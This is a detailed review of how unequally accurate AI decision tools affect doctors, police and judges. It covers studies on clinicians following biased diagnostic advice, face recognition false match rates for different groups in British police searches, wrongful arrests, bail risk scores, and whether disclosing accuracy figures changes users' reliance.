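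(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

If a program detects 18 of 20 diseased patients in a group, its true detection rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%, so it could be excellent or miss nearly a third of cases. To narrow the range to about five percentage points either side, the test would have to include 139 diseased patients from the group.

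That can mean a very large study, because most people who take a test are healthy. Walston and colleagues calculate that if 10% of patients have tuberculosis, a study needs about 1,400 men and 1,400 women to include 139 diseased patients of each sex. Of 21 datasets that researchers had used to test tuberculosis programs, 14 were probably too small by this standard. For a group that makes up a tenth of patients, the study would need about 13,900 people in total. Breast cancer is rarer, so at the detection rate of the Swedish screening trial with AI support, a study would need roughly 22,000 women from each group.

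Even 139 diseased patients per group may be too few to compare groups. If each group's sensitivity is uncertain by five percentage points either way, the difference between two groups is uncertain by about seven. A study could easily miss a real gap of five points, so a small study that finds no significant difference is weak evidence of equal accuracy.

Small samples can also make gaps appear where none exist. An audit that compares 20 groups with the overall figure, using the usual 5% test of significance, will produce about one false alarm on average even when the program is equally accurate for everyone. The audit of the intensive care model flagged five groups without adjusting for the number of groups examined, and described its results as exploratory.

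Developers can measure accuracy for a minority without recruiting tens of thousands of people if they deliberately recruit more patients from that group, because the number of those patients matters, not their share of the total. Martin and colleagues did this with the oximeters, and 150 of their 903 patients had dark skin. Walston and colleagues suggest that hospitals without records of patients' race or ethnicity could test a product on a shared set of images from enough patients in each group. Such a test can reveal a weakness in the product, but its accuracy figures may not apply to a hospital with different scanners and patients.

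## Does missing information about a group lead to unwarranted reliance?

A doctor who can't find a program's accuracy for a patient's group may know only its average accuracy, and the FDA's public documents often omit even that. The concern is that she will apply the average to every patient, won't learn from experience that accuracy differs between groups, and so will follow wrong advice more often for some groups than for others. The evidence is much stronger for some parts of this argument than for others.

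### Applying the average to everyone

A doctor who knows only a program's average error rate has no better estimate for a particular group of patients, and may not suspect that the group's rate is different. In a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, two thirds of the hospital clinicians were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

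Most of the clinicians interviewed for *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted to compare their own patient with the patients whose data trained the system. They wouldn't simply assume that the system's average accuracy applied to everyone, but without knowing who those patients were, they could only guess how much to discount it.

An AI system's accuracy in one population can be a poor guide to its accuracy in another. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* compared AI with human practitioners in real clinical settings. In the country or city where developers had built the AI, it was right 82.9% of the time and the practitioners 77.3%. Elsewhere the AI was right 74.1% of the time and the practitioners 76.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

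Some people judge a model by its average performance even when they can see a difference between groups. In *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (2023), participants chose which of several models to trust. Some worked out how biased each model was and avoided the bias, but others ignored it and compared average performance. Participants also tolerated more bias when choosing for themselves than when choosing for a client. So missing information can't be the only reason people overlook group differences, though choosing a model is a different task from deciding whether to follow its advice about one patient.

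### What a doctor can learn from her own patients

Suppose 2% of a doctor's patients have a certain disease, and 10% of her patients, with or without the disease, belong to group B. One in every 500 of her patients is therefore in group B and has the disease. Her program finds 95% of cases in other patients but only 65% in group B. The table shows how many cases in group B she could expect this program to miss, compared with one that works equally well for everyone.

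| Patients seen | Diseased patients in group B | Expected misses at 95% sensitivity | Expected misses at 65% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 1 | 7 |

If she sees 20 patients a day, she needs 250 working days to see 5,000. She could then conclude that the program is weak for group B if it has missed at least two of the ten cases. With this rule, she would wrongly judge a program that catches 95% of group B's cases to be weak about 9% of the time, and would wrongly clear one that catches 65% equally often. So she could learn a good deal in about a year, provided that she heard about every missed case and kept a separate count for group B.

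Doctors seldom do either. Among all 5,000 patients, the doctor could expect eight misses, 3.5 from group B and 4.5 from everyone else. Those numbers look unremarkable unless she remembers that group B had only ten of the 100 cases.

She is also much more likely to hear about the program's successes than its misses, because flagged patients have further tests and the others go home. If she learns of only one miss in five, she will know of about 6.5 cases in group B that the program found and 0.7 that it missed, so it will seem to have found 90% of the cases.

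False alarms come to light sooner than missed cases, but they can mislead the doctor about which group the program serves badly. In the X-ray study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, the Boston classifier gave fewer false alarms in the groups where it missed more disease. Suppose this doctor's program wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients in group B and 10% of healthy patients outside it. On average, 21% of its flags in group B will be correct, compared with 16% in other patients. She could reasonably conclude that the program works better for group B, even though it misses seven times as large a share of that group's cases.

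Doctors learn more from experience where the disease is common. In a specialist clinic where 30% of patients have it, the doctor would see ten diseased patients from group B among her first 330 or so patients. Fifty doctors who pooled their results could also collect 50 cases of the disease in group B by the time each had seen 500 patients. The argument that experience doesn't correct users is therefore strongest for rare diseases and for doctors who learn only from their own patients.

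### When practice makes the errors worse

People who use a system repeatedly can also learn to make its mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked participants to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells. For half the participants, a sample showed the disease if most of its cells were dark, and for the other half if most were light. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples, getting 50 right and all ten in which 40% of the cells were dark wrong. Its errors were all on one recognisable kind of sample, as a program's errors might all be on one group of patients.

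In an experiment with 199 people recruited online, participants who used the AI misclassified 35% of the samples that it got wrong, while those without it misclassified 6%. The AI's users made more of these errors over time. After the researchers turned the AI off, they still misclassified 18% of such samples, compared with 5% for people who had never used it.

A further experiment with 197 people found an even more persistent effect. People who started with the AI misclassified 37% of the critical samples while using it and 33% afterwards. The others worked alone first, but this didn't protect them. Their error rate rose from 7% to 37% once they received the AI's advice. About 81% of participants reported noticing the AI's mistakes, which means many followed its advice despite knowing it could be wrong.

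Vicente and Matute suggest that people may have learned a new rule from the AI's labels or needed time to return to careful checking. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* also found that, across a range of tasks, people who repeatedly used a biased AI became more biased themselves.

Most clinical work differs from the tissue task. Participants could have done the task almost perfectly by looking at the colours, so they had little reason to use the AI. A doctor often needs the advice because she can't see the answer, which makes a systematic error harder to notice but also gives her a better reason to follow the system. The participants also weren't clinicians, and after the practice round they had to judge the AI's labels without being told the correct answers.

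### Clinicians who receive biased advice

Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital clinicians, each participant read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including the results of examinations, laboratory tests and a chest X-ray. For each case, they judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The first two cases came without AI predictions, the next six came with them, and the last came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

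Three of the six AI predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One model gave patients aged 80 or older a high probability of pneumonia, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that another tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight patients.

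About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the parts of the X-ray that the model based its prediction on. For the biased models, the heatmap marked irrelevant features such as low bone density or body fat. The researchers expected clinicians to notice this and reject the advice.

| | Change in accuracy without heatmap | Change in accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
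| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to clinicians' 73% accuracy without AI. Accuracy was higher with the heatmap than without it, by 1.5 points for the standard model and 2.2 points for the biased ones. If clinicians had used the heatmaps to detect bias, we would expect a much larger improvement for the biased models. Instead, clinicians who saw a model highlight bones or fat mostly made the same mistakes as those who saw no explanation. Without the heatmaps, most of the fall in accuracy with the biased models came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that patients didn't have.

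The experiment shows that clinicians followed advice that was wrong for a particular kind of patient, but it can't show that they did so because they lacked an accuracy figure for that kind of patient. No participants received such a figure, and none saw equally frequent errors without a demographic pattern. Each participant also saw only three biased predictions, so they had little chance to notice a pattern themselves.

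*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested more directly whether biased advice makes people treat groups differently. The researchers gave 438 clinicians and 516 members of the public eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis hotline, each describing a man in a mental health emergency. Participants decided whether to send medical help or call the police, and were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. For each call, the researchers randomly varied whether the summary described the man as Black or white and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

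Without AI advice, neither clinicians nor the public called the police significantly more often for Black or Muslim men. Other participants received advice from a language model that the researchers had trained to recommend the police more often for these men. When the advice was worded as an instruction, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for Black men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion wasn't mentioned. For example, a clinician who would call the police for 30% of white men would do so for about 40% of Black men in the same circumstances. The effects on the public were similar, at 1.55 for Black men and 1.72 for Muslim men.

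The wording of the advice made a large difference. A biased recommendation to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of doing so by 2.82. Some participants instead saw only a flag saying that the model had identified a risk of violence, with no recommended action. Biased flags had no clear effect on clinicians' odds of calling the police, and with flags the biased model no longer produced significant differences between groups.

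Flags also reduced the influence of good advice. A recommendation from an unbiased model multiplied clinicians' odds of calling the police by 2.74, but a flag from the same model multiplied them by only 1.57. Members of the public barely responded to flags from either model. The gentler wording may therefore protect people partly by making them pay less attention to the system, which would be a disadvantage if the system were usually right.

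Adam and colleagues assigned the men's identities at random, so their experiment is good evidence that biased advice can cause unequal decisions. They note that they stated race and religion openly, and that a name or a voice might have brought out biases that participants already had. No laboratory test can settle who was right about a hotline call, so the experiment measures unequal treatment rather than diagnostic errors.

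### An equally accurate system and a wider gap

In both experiments the system was the source of the bias. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) found that a gap between groups can also grow when the system is equally accurate for everyone. The participants were 389 dermatologists, 459 primary-care physicians, and some trainees and other doctors, from 39 countries. They diagnosed images from a set of 364 photographs of 46 skin diseases, spread almost evenly over the six Fitzpatrick skin types. For each image, they named up to three possible diagnoses, most likely first. If the AI's suggestion wasn't among them, they could make it their leading diagnosis, add it to their list or ignore it. They then learned the correct answer.

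The researchers randomly assigned each doctor to one of two versions of the AI. The ordinary version was right 47% of the time and about equally accurate across skin tones. The researchers made the other version by correcting many of its errors, which raised accuracy to 84%. They told doctors only that the AI was not perfectly accurate. Knowing the figures might have changed how often doctors followed the AI's suggestions. In practice, a doctor may know that a product is approved without knowing how well it works for local patients.

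Without AI, dermatologists included the right diagnosis in their list for 38% of images and primary-care physicians for 19%. Doctors overall were four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. On the eight main diseases, the ordinary AI raised the accuracy of the leading diagnosis from 27% to 36% for dermatologists and from 13% to 22% for primary-care physicians.

However, the gap between light and dark skin widened by five percentage points among primary-care physicians, though it didn't widen significantly among dermatologists. Patients with dark skin probably still benefited. Primary-care physicians gained nine points on average, so if a third of the images showed dark skin, they gained about 11 points on light skin and six on dark skin.

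Overreliance on wrong suggestions doesn't explain the wider gap. Groh and colleagues also counted how often the right diagnosis appeared anywhere in a doctor's final list. Adding a wrong AI suggestion to the list can't lower this score, yet the gap widened by five points on this measure too. Primary-care physicians must have gained fewer right diagnoses from the AI on dark skin, most likely because they rejected more of its correct suggestions. Groh and colleagues suggest that generalists know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin.

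This complicates the argument about missing group figures, because the user's own accuracy can also differ between groups. A doctor should follow a system more readily for patients she is worse at diagnosing, provided the system is no less accurate for them. If the primary-care physicians had always adopted the AI's suggestion as their leading diagnosis, they would have been right about 47% of the time on both light and dark skin, and the gap would have almost disappeared. A published figure showing equal accuracy might have encouraged them to accept more suggestions on dark skin. Missing information about a group can therefore contribute to underreliance as well as overreliance.

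Other studies have also found differences in doctors' own accuracy across skin tones. Ding, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones*, reviewed 16 studies of doctors and medical students. Accuracy was lower on darker skin in 11 studies, higher in three and not significantly different in two. They rated the certainty of this evidence as very low, partly because the studies varied so much. None of the studies took place where most patients have darker skin, and only the experiment by Groh and colleagues tested support from AI. In it, primary-care physicians who mostly saw white patients were seven points less accurate on dark skin, which suggests that practice with a group affects accuracy.

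The doctors in this experiment also handled the AI's errors better than the argument would predict. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, they replaced a correct leading diagnosis with it less than 2% of the time. They also responded to the AI's overall accuracy, although nobody had told them what it was. On images for which both versions made the same suggestion, dermatologists changed their list 40% of the time with the ordinary version and 47% with the better one, and primary-care physicians did so 54% and 61% of the time. Since the suggestions were identical, the doctors must have learned from the other images how accurate their version was. However, they were shown the correct answer after every image and had only an overall accuracy to learn.

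### Does telling users about a group change their reliance?

The claim that missing accuracy figures for groups cause unwarranted reliance is partly an inference. It draws on audits that find gaps between groups, the lack of published group figures, and experiments in which people follow biased advice. No published experiment appears to have tested the claim most directly, by randomly showing some clinicians a system's accuracy for each patient group and others only its average, then comparing how often the two sets of clinicians followed wrong advice for each group. Several experiments have tested parts of the claim or something close to it.

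One of them shows how little knowing an AI's average accuracy can help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) repeated the tissue task with 175 students and randomly varied what they told them about the AI's overall accuracy. None of the students learned which samples it got wrong. Its true error rate was 17%, which they rounded to 20% in the instructions.

| What students were told | Their errors where the AI was wrong | Their estimate of the AI's error rate |
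|---|---|---|
| No accuracy figure | 29% | 22% |
| 80% of its advice is correct | 20% | 35% |
| 20% of its advice is wrong | 13% | 27% |

The students who received no figure ended up with the best estimate of the AI's average accuracy, but they followed its systematic errors most often. In Lee and See's terms, their trust could have been well calibrated and still lacked specificity. Only the difference between the first and last rows was statistically significant, and only in the second half of the phase with AI.

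Telling students that 20% of the advice was wrong seems to have made them look at the samples more carefully, which was enough because anyone could see the right answer there. The same information would help less if a doctor couldn't tell from an image whether the program was wrong. General warnings were also unreliable. In a later experiment with 243 people, those warned that AI can be biased still misclassified 32% of the critical samples, compared with 35% for those who got no warning and 4% for those who worked without AI. The warning did seem to reduce the errors that people kept making once they no longer had the AI.

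*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) came closer to testing group figures, by telling people on which kinds of case an AI tended to fail. People became more accurate overall, partly because they relied on the AI more elsewhere and partly because they overrode it where it was weak, though the second effect was inconsistent. In a task with reviews, people probably didn't know what to do with a warning because they couldn't judge the reviews any better than the AI could. A doctor who learned that a program was weak for one group would face the same problem if she was just as weak with that group.

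In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) did tell participants about a model's gender bias. Participants predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model biased against women. Some saw each applicant's gender, while others saw only the university, which could be a women's college. After ten applicants, the researchers told everyone that the model favoured one gender, and then showed them ten more applicants.

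People who saw gender often recognised the bias before anyone told them. Those who saw only the university usually didn't. When they also learned which universities were linked to women, they became more aware of the unfairness and made more favourable predictions for the disadvantaged applicants. This suggests disclosure can change decisions when users can tell which cases it applies to. But Goyal and colleagues compared the same people before and after the disclosure, so practice may explain part of the change. They also told participants about a difference in how often the model predicted repayment, not in how often it was right.

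Extra information can also increase reliance on a biased system. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), people who received the most explanatory information about a discriminatory model followed 89.3% of its errors, while the other participants followed 75.3%. People who received fuller explanations were also more likely to rate the model as fair. Users could overlook a group's accuracy figure among such explanations, or find a system more trustworthy simply because the developer had published the figure.

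Users who see a gap in accuracy between groups may still consider it acceptable. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) showed 85 people the accuracy of hypothetical cancer models for two racial groups. When models trained separately on each group differed in accuracy, participants often judged it fairer for a combined model to preserve the difference than to remove it. They were less accepting of the difference when they attributed it to unbalanced data. The study measured opinions about fairness, and someone who thinks a gap is fair could still be more careful with patients in the group for which the model is less accurate.

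A trial of showing clinicians a program's accuracy for each group would also have to measure the clinicians' own accuracy for each group. Otherwise, researchers could count it as a success when clinicians stopped following a program that performed poorly for one group but still better than they did.

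## Does the same happen outside medicine?

Nobody appears to have run such a trial in policing or the courts either. But British police chiefs learned in 2024 that their face recognition software made far more mistakes for some groups than for others, and journalists have uncovered how they responded. Studies also show how judges and child-welfare staff respond to risk scores.

### How a face search produces suspects

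Police can use software to compare a picture of an unknown suspect, for example from a security camera, with a database of photographs of known people. The software scores each photograph for its similarity to the picture and returns the highest-scoring ones as a list of candidates. Police can also set a minimum score for the list. In Britain, a trained operator compares the candidates with the picture by eye and passes any apparent match to an investigating officer, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the national system.

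The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold. Even a tiny rate matters, because one search makes a huge number of comparisons. If f is the false match rate and N the number of photographs, a search for someone who isn't in the database will return at least one candidate with probability

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ,

assuming the comparisons are independent. With a false match rate of one in ten million, a search of 180,000 photographs returns a wrong candidate 1.8% of the time. A search of 19 million photographs, about the size of Britain's Police National Database, does so 85% of the time.

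The false match rate can differ between groups because the software may give unrelated people in one group higher similarity scores than unrelated people in another. Suppose scores for unrelated people follow a bell curve, and the threshold is five standard deviations above the average for group A. About one in 3.5 million comparisons of unrelated people in group A will pass the threshold. If scores in group B are one standard deviation higher, about one in 32,000 will pass, 110 times as many. If a tenth of all comparisons are within group B and the rest are within group A, the average rate is about one in 290,000. Police who set the threshold by that average would expect about a ninth as many false matches in group B as there would be.

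### What tests of face recognition have found

Concern about these gaps grew after *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Classifying gender is a different task from recognising a person, so police can't use these figures to estimate how often a search will go wrong.

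The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 facial recognition algorithms in 2019, using about 18 million photographs. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten to a hundred, as CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026) notes. They were generally higher for women than for men, and for African and East Asian faces than for Eastern European ones. But some algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, and some of the most accurate search algorithms showed little difference between groups.

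Large gaps persist in newer systems. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), by CaraComp, which sells such software, cites a Federation of American Scientists article about the top-performing system as of March 2025. That system's false positive rate for West African women older than 65 was 358 times its rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. The ratio compares two very different groups and doesn't show how common the mistakes are. If the lower rate were one in a million, the higher would be about one in 2,800.

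The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives error rates for the Cognitec software that police use to search the Police National Database. The laboratory used pictures of 401 people, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, and about 180,000 custody photographs, divided evenly among Asian, Black and white men and women. When the person was in the database and there was no threshold, the software ranked the right photograph first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

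When the person isn't in the database, any candidate the search returns is wrong. The last four columns of the table show how often such searches returned one.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives: everyone | White people | Black people | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
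| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the average false positive rate of 2.7% greatly overstates the rate for white people and greatly understates it for Black women. The rate for Black women is about 100 times the rate for white women (0.1%), but that ratio is imprecise because the figure for white women probably reflects a single false positive. At 0.70, the ratio falls to about five, although the gap in percentage points is much larger.

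These differences affect how strong a candidate is as evidence. Suppose half the people police search for are in the database. At a threshold of 0.75, a search that returns someone has found the right person about 98% of the time if the person in the picture is white, but only about 72% of the time if she is a Black woman. An officer who has seen the software succeed with white suspects could easily trust it too much when the suspect is a Black woman.

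The laboratory's figures can't be applied directly to real searches. The national database is about 100 times larger, which makes false positives more likely, but it isn't evenly divided between groups. Most of the test pictures were also clear, while police often have only a blurred image from a security camera.

A false match harms someone in the database, not the unknown person in the picture. The laboratory estimated who would wrongly be ranked first if police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian men would make up 27% of the people wrongly ranked first, though they account for about 7% of the arrests. White men would make up 29%, though they account for 69% of the arrests.

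### When police chiefs learned about the errors

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs received similar findings in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council responded by raising the threshold enough to greatly reduce the differences between groups. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

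The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many good leads police lost, because it counts correct and wrong candidates together. In the laboratory, 92% of searches found the right person even at a threshold of 0.90. Poor images probably produce lower scores, though, so police may have lost many more correct matches in practice at the higher threshold. They had reason to object, but they restored a setting they knew produced more errors for women, Black people and those under about 40.

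The public learned of the problem in December 2025. The Home Office said in its summary that the software found the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police used. It described the errors only by saying that the software was more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". The rates for each group were only in the full report. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had heard about the bias only the week before, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

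The Home Office also said that police had reissued their guidance and that a replacement algorithm could run at settings with no significant difference between groups. Cognitec says its newer versions are much less biased than the one police were using, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

The Home Office tells officers to treat every result as intelligence rather than evidence, and to look for other evidence before acting on it. But CaraComp reports that in November 2026 police inspectors found that some officers had relied too heavily on possible matches without enough checks. British police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, but that percentage doesn't measure how many of the matches were right.

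London's Metropolitan Police uses a different system to scan live crowds for people on a watchlist, and it does much better by the available figures. In 2024–25, 2,067 of its 2,077 alerts were correct, according to POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office. Those searches used a different algorithm and threshold from the national database's, so the figures are weak evidence of that database's accuracy. They also don't show how the ten false alerts divided between groups. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that when the National Physical Laboratory tested the force's software in 2023, it found significantly more false positives for Black people than for others at lower thresholds.

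### Wrongful arrests

CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years. In one case, police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he hadn't been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge has allowed him to sue the detective, ruling that an uncorroborated AI match can't justify an arrest.

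According to Osorio's complaint, the department's own policy treated a match as only an investigative lead, which couldn't establish a suspect's identity. If so, the detective had the right general warning. But an officer who knows that a match is only a lead still doesn't know whether candidates are right 98% or 72% of the time, or for which people.

A Tennessee woman spent six months in jail after a false facial recognition match. Her complaint alleges that police in North Dakota treated the match alone as grounds for arrest, according to *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026). *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (CaraComp, 2026) reports that the police deny wrongdoing. Officers in Jacksonville, Florida, also made wrongful arrests after treating possible matches as grounds for arrest instead of leads, according to *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police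 show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026).

Comparing the two faces again is a weak safeguard against this mistake. The software picks the most similar face from thousands or millions, so even a wrong candidate may look a lot like the suspect. An officer who agrees with the match may only be seeing the resemblance that put the candidate on the list. Phone records or a receipt from another city would be better evidence, because they don't depend on what the person looks like.

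These cases show that a false match can lead to an arrest when officers don't check it, even in a department whose policy requires more than a match. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because they come to light through lawsuits and journalism, and nobody knows how many searches produced them. By November 2025, British police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, but Wilding and Boffey point out that the number of people questioned after a false match is unknown.

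A list of arrests also can't show that gaps in accuracy caused them. If most of the people wrongly arrested belong to one group, the reason could be that the software makes more errors about that group, that police search for its members more often, or that officers check matches to its members less carefully. Eyewitnesses also misidentify people, so some of the arrests might have happened without the software. None of these reports describes officers who knew the error rate for the suspect's group, so the cases can't show whether that knowledge would have made officers more careful.

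### Risk scores in courts and child welfare

Experiments give better evidence about cause, and several have tested scores that predict what a person will do. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked online workers to read descriptions of real defendants and estimate how likely each was to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Some participants also saw a program's estimate. Seeing it made them more accurate, but still less accurate than the program alone. It also pulled their estimates upward more strongly for Black defendants and downward more strongly for white ones. So even if a score is equally accurate for both groups, people can introduce a racial difference by using it differently for each.

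In a second paper that year, Green and Chen found that people couldn't judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's, and didn't rely more on the algorithm when it was more accurate. The participants were members of the public with only a small payment at stake, so judges may behave differently.

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, handled a program's mistakes better. They take calls about suspected abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator, and the program helps by scoring the risk that the child will later be removed from home. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the displayed scores with the correct ones. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

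Staff had heard the caller's allegations and could look up the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit. An officer comparing two similar faces may have no such information until someone looks for other evidence. The study used real decisions, but nobody assigned the errors at random, so calls with wrong scores may have differed from other calls in ways that also affected the decision.

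*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial involving real decisions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides after an arrest whether to release someone without payment or require cash bail, a deposit the person must pay to be released. A program used age and criminal history, but not race or gender, to rate each person's risk of missing court, committing a new crime or committing a violent one. A formula turned the ratings into a recommendation, which judges saw in about half of 1,891 cases, chosen at random. The table gives the share of people required to pay cash bail.

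| | Judge didn't see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Program recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Program recommended release without payment | 15% | 11% |
| All cases | 25% | 26% |

Judges' decisions matched the program's recommendation in 70% of cases when they had not seen it and in 76% when they had. The recommendations brought some decisions into line with the program but hardly changed the total number of people who had to pay.

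To find out whether these decisions were better, the researchers had to deal with missing outcomes, because nobody can observe what a person given cash bail would have done if released without payment. The number of people wrongly given cash bail equals the number who would have caused no trouble if released without payment, minus the number whom judges did release that way and who caused none. Because the researchers assigned cases at random, the first number should be about the same whether or not judges saw the recommendation. It therefore cancels out when the researchers compare the two sets of cases, leaving only the number of people released without payment who caused no trouble, which they can count.

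The recommendations didn't significantly improve the accuracy of judges' decisions. The program alone tended to do worse than the judges, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who would have caused no trouble. So the judges' frequent disagreement with it wasn't simply underreliance. These were interim results from one county, and they depend on treating a needless cash bail and a wrongful release as equally bad. They also don't show whether judges used the recommendations differently for Black and white defendants.

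### What differs from medicine

A doctor is supposed to act in the patient's interest, so doctor and patient both want the diagnosis to be right. A detective has no such duty to the person in the database, who may not know about the search until police come to the door. Detectives want to solve the case, and a possible match gives them a lead, which is why forces objected when the higher threshold removed most of their matches.

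Officers can reasonably want matches if they only follow them up. Under the rule from Vafa and colleagues, if a wrong lead does a tenth as much harm as a right lead does good, a candidate is worth investigating when the chance of a match exceeds 9%. If a wrongful arrest does 99 times as much harm as a correct arrest does good, an officer should be more than 99% sure before making an arrest. A system can therefore be good enough for choosing whom to investigate but far from good enough to justify an arrest. The innocent person bears most of the harm from a wrongful arrest, so an officer who counts only the harm to the police will accept too much risk.

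Users outside medicine also get less feedback, and it can push them in the opposite direction. Doctors tend to hear about a program's false alarms sooner than about the diseases it missed. A judge may hear that someone she released has committed a new crime, but if she sets bail that a person can't pay, she never finds out whether that person would have committed one. Experience could therefore make her harsher even if most of her mistakes already come from being too harsh. Police can discover a false match when a suspect proves he was elsewhere, as Osorio did. But CaraComp reports that British forces don't always record their searches, and a force that doesn't can't count its false matches or compare them between groups.

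## What helps users tell a system's right answers from its wrong ones?

Few doctors, judges or police officers get enough feedback to learn where a system errs. Researchers have therefore tried giving people more information along with the advice, and changing the order in which they work. These changes may help people tell right advice from wrong, or may only make them follow all advice more often or less often, whether it is right or wrong.

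Suppose a dermatologist must classify each lesion as benign or malignant. She agrees with her program in 70% of the cases where it is right and 50% of those where it is wrong. If the program is right 80% of the time, she is right 66% of the time. A remedy that raised both rates of agreement by ten percentage points would raise her accuracy to 72%, although she would be no better at spotting the program's mistakes. A remedy that raised her agreement with right advice to 80% and lowered her agreement with wrong advice to 40% would raise her accuracy to 76%.

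When the program is bad, only improving her judgement of its advice helps. If the program were right 40% of the time, this would raise her accuracy from 58% to 68%, while raising both rates would lower it to 56%.

### Stating the average accuracy

An average accuracy figure applies equally to every answer, so it gives users no reason to believe one answer more than another. At best, it can bring their overall trust closer to what the system's accuracy justifies.

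*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) measured how often lay people changed their predictions to match a model's. The predictions were about speed dating, according to a literature review in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025). People trusted the model more when its stated accuracy was higher, but they also responded to the accuracy they observed. According to slides from the Origen Workshop, the stated figure mattered less once people had seen how the model performed. Clinicians rarely see clearly how a model performs, so a published figure may influence them for longer.

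In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2022), participants judged whether images showed real people or computer-generated faces, with advice from an AI that was right either 60% or 90% of the time. A sentence above each image gave the AI's accuracy as 60% or 90%, but the stated figure was correct for only half the participants. About 50 people took part in each condition.

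| True accuracy of the AI | Stated accuracy | Agreement with the AI | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| 60% | 90% | 59.6% | 60.8% |
| 90% | 60% | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| 90% | 90% | 65.4% | 65.2% |

Since each face was either real or fake, the averages show roughly which advice participants followed. When participants were told that the 60% accurate AI was 90% accurate, rather than 60%, their agreement with its right answers rose from about 63% to 67%, and their agreement with its wrong answers rose from about 45% to 48%. Either difference could be due to chance, but if the false figure had any effect, it increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

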